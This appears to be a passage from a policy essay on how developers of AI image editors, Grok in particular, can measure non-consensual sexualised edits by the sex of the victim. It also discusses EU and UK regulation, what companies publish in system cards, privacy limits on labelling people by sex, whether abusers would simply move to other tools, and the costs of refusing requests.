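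The developer can also use the counts to decide what to work on first. Raising the filter's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent stops another 12,150 abusive edits of women, but only 2,850 of men. If both improvements take the same effort, the engineers should start with requests about women, such as those for bunny suits and transparent fabric. This doesn't require a preference for women over men, and the order would be reversed for a type of abuse that falls mostly on men. The engineers can then use what they learn in a filter that checks everybody.

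### Measuring after release

The number of edits a filter blocks doesn't show how many abusive edits it lets through. In the example, the filter would let through about 9.5 million edits, of which 30,000, or 0.3 per cent, are abusive. If staff read a random 10,000 of them, they would find about 31 abusive edits, perhaps 25 of women and six of men. With numbers that small, the true ratio of women to men could be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

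Fontana and colleagues handled the same problem by having a person read only what a deliberately oversensitive model had flagged. A developer can do the same, as long as the flagging model is not also the one that does the filtering, since it would miss the same things twice. The developer must also read many of the conversations that the model did not flag. Fontana and colleagues checked 100, and even one missed case among them would represent about 470 in the whole set, nearly a third of the number they confirmed.

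User reports are easier to collect, but they depend on victims finding the pictures and on the company making it worthwhile to complain. In a 2024 audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringement. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright but removed none of the others within three weeks. People stop filling in a form when they learn that it doesn't work, so a fall in reports may mean that victims have given up.

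A developer also needs to take a measurement before it changes anything. X restricted Grok in January, and Fontana and colleagues began collecting data in February, so they had no earlier figure for comparison. The daily rate in their data was usually a few per cent but once rose above 6, so a company could find an improvement or a deterioration just by choosing which days to compare.

### The duty to assess risk in the European Union

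The Digital Services Act comes closest to making such a review compulsory. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the serious risks of their services every year, including the severity and probability of each. The Act names gender-based violence among the risks, so a platform cannot assess only abuse in general. Platforms must also assess the risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation of X covers whether the company made this assessment for Grok.

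In a case against Meta over scam advertisements, the Commission has said more about what it expects. It preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess how severe and how probable these advertisements were, or examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely the same through four annual reports. Meta can still contest the findings, and the maximum fine is 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If the Commission applies the same standard to X, X will find it hard to defend Grok's absence from the annual reports that Vergnolle read.

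The Act has limits as a model for developers. It sets no threshold for acceptable harm and doesn't require companies to publish the share of victims of each sex. Its duties apply to platforms and search engines, so a company that sells an editor as a separate app may have no duty under it to assess anything.

The Act lets outside researchers ask a platform for publicly available data, which should let them check the platform's claims. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025, and X refused. They then collected public posts through accounts they had made for the purpose, which probably broke X's rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

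### Ofcom's guidance on women and girls

Britain's guidance is more detailed and less binding. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and Ofcom must advise them on harms that disproportionately affect women and girls. It published its final advice in November 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025), Ofcom expects companies to test new features for abuse before release and wants the services with the highest risk and largest reach to do more than others.

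The draft came closer than the Digital Services Act to asking for step 1 of the review. It suggested that companies publish data on reports and their outcomes by gender and by race. Such data can reveal who suffers most and whether the company takes some people's complaints less seriously. The draft also said that some features are harmless or very useful to most people and dangerous to a few, and left companies to choose between removing them and changing their default settings.

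Ofcom says that the more than 60 examples of good practice in the guidance go beyond what the law requires, and it will report on the industry's progress in summer 2027. Glitch, a British charity that campaigns against online abuse, welcomes the emphasis on safe design in its response, *Protecting Women and Girls’ Online*, but argues that voluntary advice is too weak and asks for at least a statutory code. The legal duties also had a gap in January 2026. CIR pointed out that they seemed to cover Grok's pictures on X but not the same pictures on Grok's own website.

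### What AI developers publish

AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing its risks and the results of safety tests. OpenAI's cards for its image and video tools come close to breaking down misuse by group, but they don't do it. The 2022 card for DALL-E 2 warned that users could edit photographs to add or remove religious clothing such as a hijab, as WIRED found people doing with Grok four years later, but gave no rates for such abuse. The 2025 card for ChatGPT's image generator measured how often people in the generated pictures looked male or female when the request did not specify, to test whether the model favoured one sex. The card for Sora 2, the video app, reported tests of sexual content that used a real person's likeness, including how often the safeguards wrongly refused harmless requests. It did not report the results separately for men and women.

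OpenAI was thus able to count both the men and women in its pictures and the failures of its safeguards, and could have combined the two counts with little extra work. These documents come from one company, and others may break misuse down internally. But xAI rated the risk of sexualised deepfakes "low", which suggests that it learned little from any counts it made.

A company has some reason to be careful about what it publishes. Fontana and colleagues withheld the wording of successful requests because a list of them would serve as instructions. But an abuser learns nothing useful from knowing that a filter stops 92 per cent of abusive edits of women and 85 per cent of those of men. Companies' more likely reason for keeping such figures private is that lawyers and journalists could use them.

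### Inferring people's sex, and groups too small to count

A developer who reports results by sex has to decide which people in the pictures are women, usually without asking them. Software can do this fairly well from appearance, as the model that Fontana and colleagues used did. But that model classified all of the roughly 1,800 targets as feminine or masculine and none as androgynous or unclear, so it works poorly for people who fit neither description. It classifies people by how they look, which is also what an abuser sees, and not by how they would describe themselves.

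Such mistakes usually make the imbalance look smaller. If the software mislabelled 5 per cent of women as men and 5 per cent of men as women, a true share of 81 per cent women would appear as 78 per cent, and the ratio of women to men would appear as 3.5 instead of 4.3.

The objection that this is intrusive is stronger. A company that labels everyone in every photograph by sex creates a database it doesn't need, which someone could steal or misuse. It can avoid this by labelling only a sample. About 1,500 abusive edits, half a per cent of the 300,000 in the example, are enough to estimate the women's share to within two percentage points. Staff can then delete the labels and keep the totals. The filter can work without data on anybody's sex, because it checks what the edit does to the person in the picture. Ofcom's draft also recommends using data about people only in aggregate, and reminds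 companies that British data protection law still applies. Some intrusion is unavoidable, since someone has to look at pictures of victims who have not agreed to it.

Differences in risk are harder to measure for small groups. Among 1,500 abusive edits, a group that accounts for 0.5 per cent of abuse would appear about seven or eight times, and twice that number could be chance. Even a large difference may depend on one person. Ofcom's draft cites a 2017 study by Amnesty International, in which Black, Asian and minority ethnic women in the British parliament received 41 per cent of the abusive tweets, although there were almost eight times as many white women members. Their risk was therefore between five and six times as high. But one of them, Diane Abbott, received a very large part of the abuse, and without her the group's risk was only 35 per cent higher than white women's.

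A developer can compensate by looking for such cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. It can search for edits that remove a headscarf, run matched tests with photographs of people from the group, and ask organisations that represent them what they see. These methods do not produce a reliable rate of abuse, and an empty row in the table does not prove safety. Some groups will always be too small for a reliable rate, so the developer has to act on a few serious cases, as it would with a fault that had injured a few customers.

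### If abusers would go elsewhere

The most common practical objection is that a filter achieves nothing, because anyone it refuses will use another tool. Ding and colleagues compare attempts to stop these pictures to whack-a-mole. After Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, many of the forum's more than 90,000 subscribers moved to MrDeepFakes. DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, directed its users there for technical help. Ding and colleagues count 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, from training data to payment services, and no developer controls more than a few of them.

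Displacement would reduce the benefit of a filter, but would remove it only if everyone the filter refused made the same picture elsewhere. In the example, the filter for everyone stops 270,000 abusive edits a month, and it would still prevent 135,000 if half of the people it refused did so. The evidence for displacement comes mostly from people who had joined a forum for making such pictures. Grok's users were already on X for other reasons, and about 670 of the 839 abusers that Fontana and colleagues identified appeared only once in their sample. Some of them probably made other pictures that the sample missed, but it seems unlikely that all of them would sign up to an undressing site.

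Abusers also move towards permissive tools. Ding and colleagues report that Telegram groups have been helping people make these pictures with Grok. CIR noted in January that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were far less visibly abused. Part of that difference is because their answers are private, but an editor with no safeguards will attract abusers whom other tools have refused. Its developer then makes other companies' filters less effective, and cannot use their limited effect as an excuse for having no safeguards.

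The defender has a point about severity. If Grok refuses to make a bikini picture of a woman, the man who asked may go to an undressing site that makes a full nude, which may leave her worse off. But the site returns the picture privately, while Grok posted its pictures under the women's own photographs. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A developer can look for displacement by comparing visits to undressing sites before and after it tightens its filter, although visits change for many other reasons.

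If the developer releases a model that people can download, the objection is much stronger, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot put them back. The review then has to happen almost entirely before release, and cleaning the training data matters more than any filter.

### Refusing what people ask for

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so software that refuses to undress a stranger in a picture isn't being paternalistic, because it is protecting the stranger. Some people will think it paternalistic for software to decide which pictures adults may make, and that complaint fits better when a user wants a revealing picture of herself. At the rate Fontana and colleagues found, about 11,000 of the 300,000 edits that the hypothetical filter treats as abusive would come from users who say the picture shows them.

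A filter that accepted a user's claim to be the person pictured without proof would be useless, since abusers would quickly learn to make it. The developer can offer a way to prove the claim, such as the recording OpenAI required before people could appear in Sora 2 videos. That takes effort and gives the company a record of the user's face, which many people who want such a picture would rather not provide. Those who decline lose something they were entitled to want, and the developer should admit that it is refusing them for the sake of other people.

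Refusals can also silence the people they are meant to protect. Ofcom's draft mentions overzealous moderators who removed posts about breastfeeding, pictures of gay couples kissing and survivors' accounts of sexual violence. A company can find such errors the way it finds abuse, by reading a sample of what its filter refused and comparing error rates for women and men.
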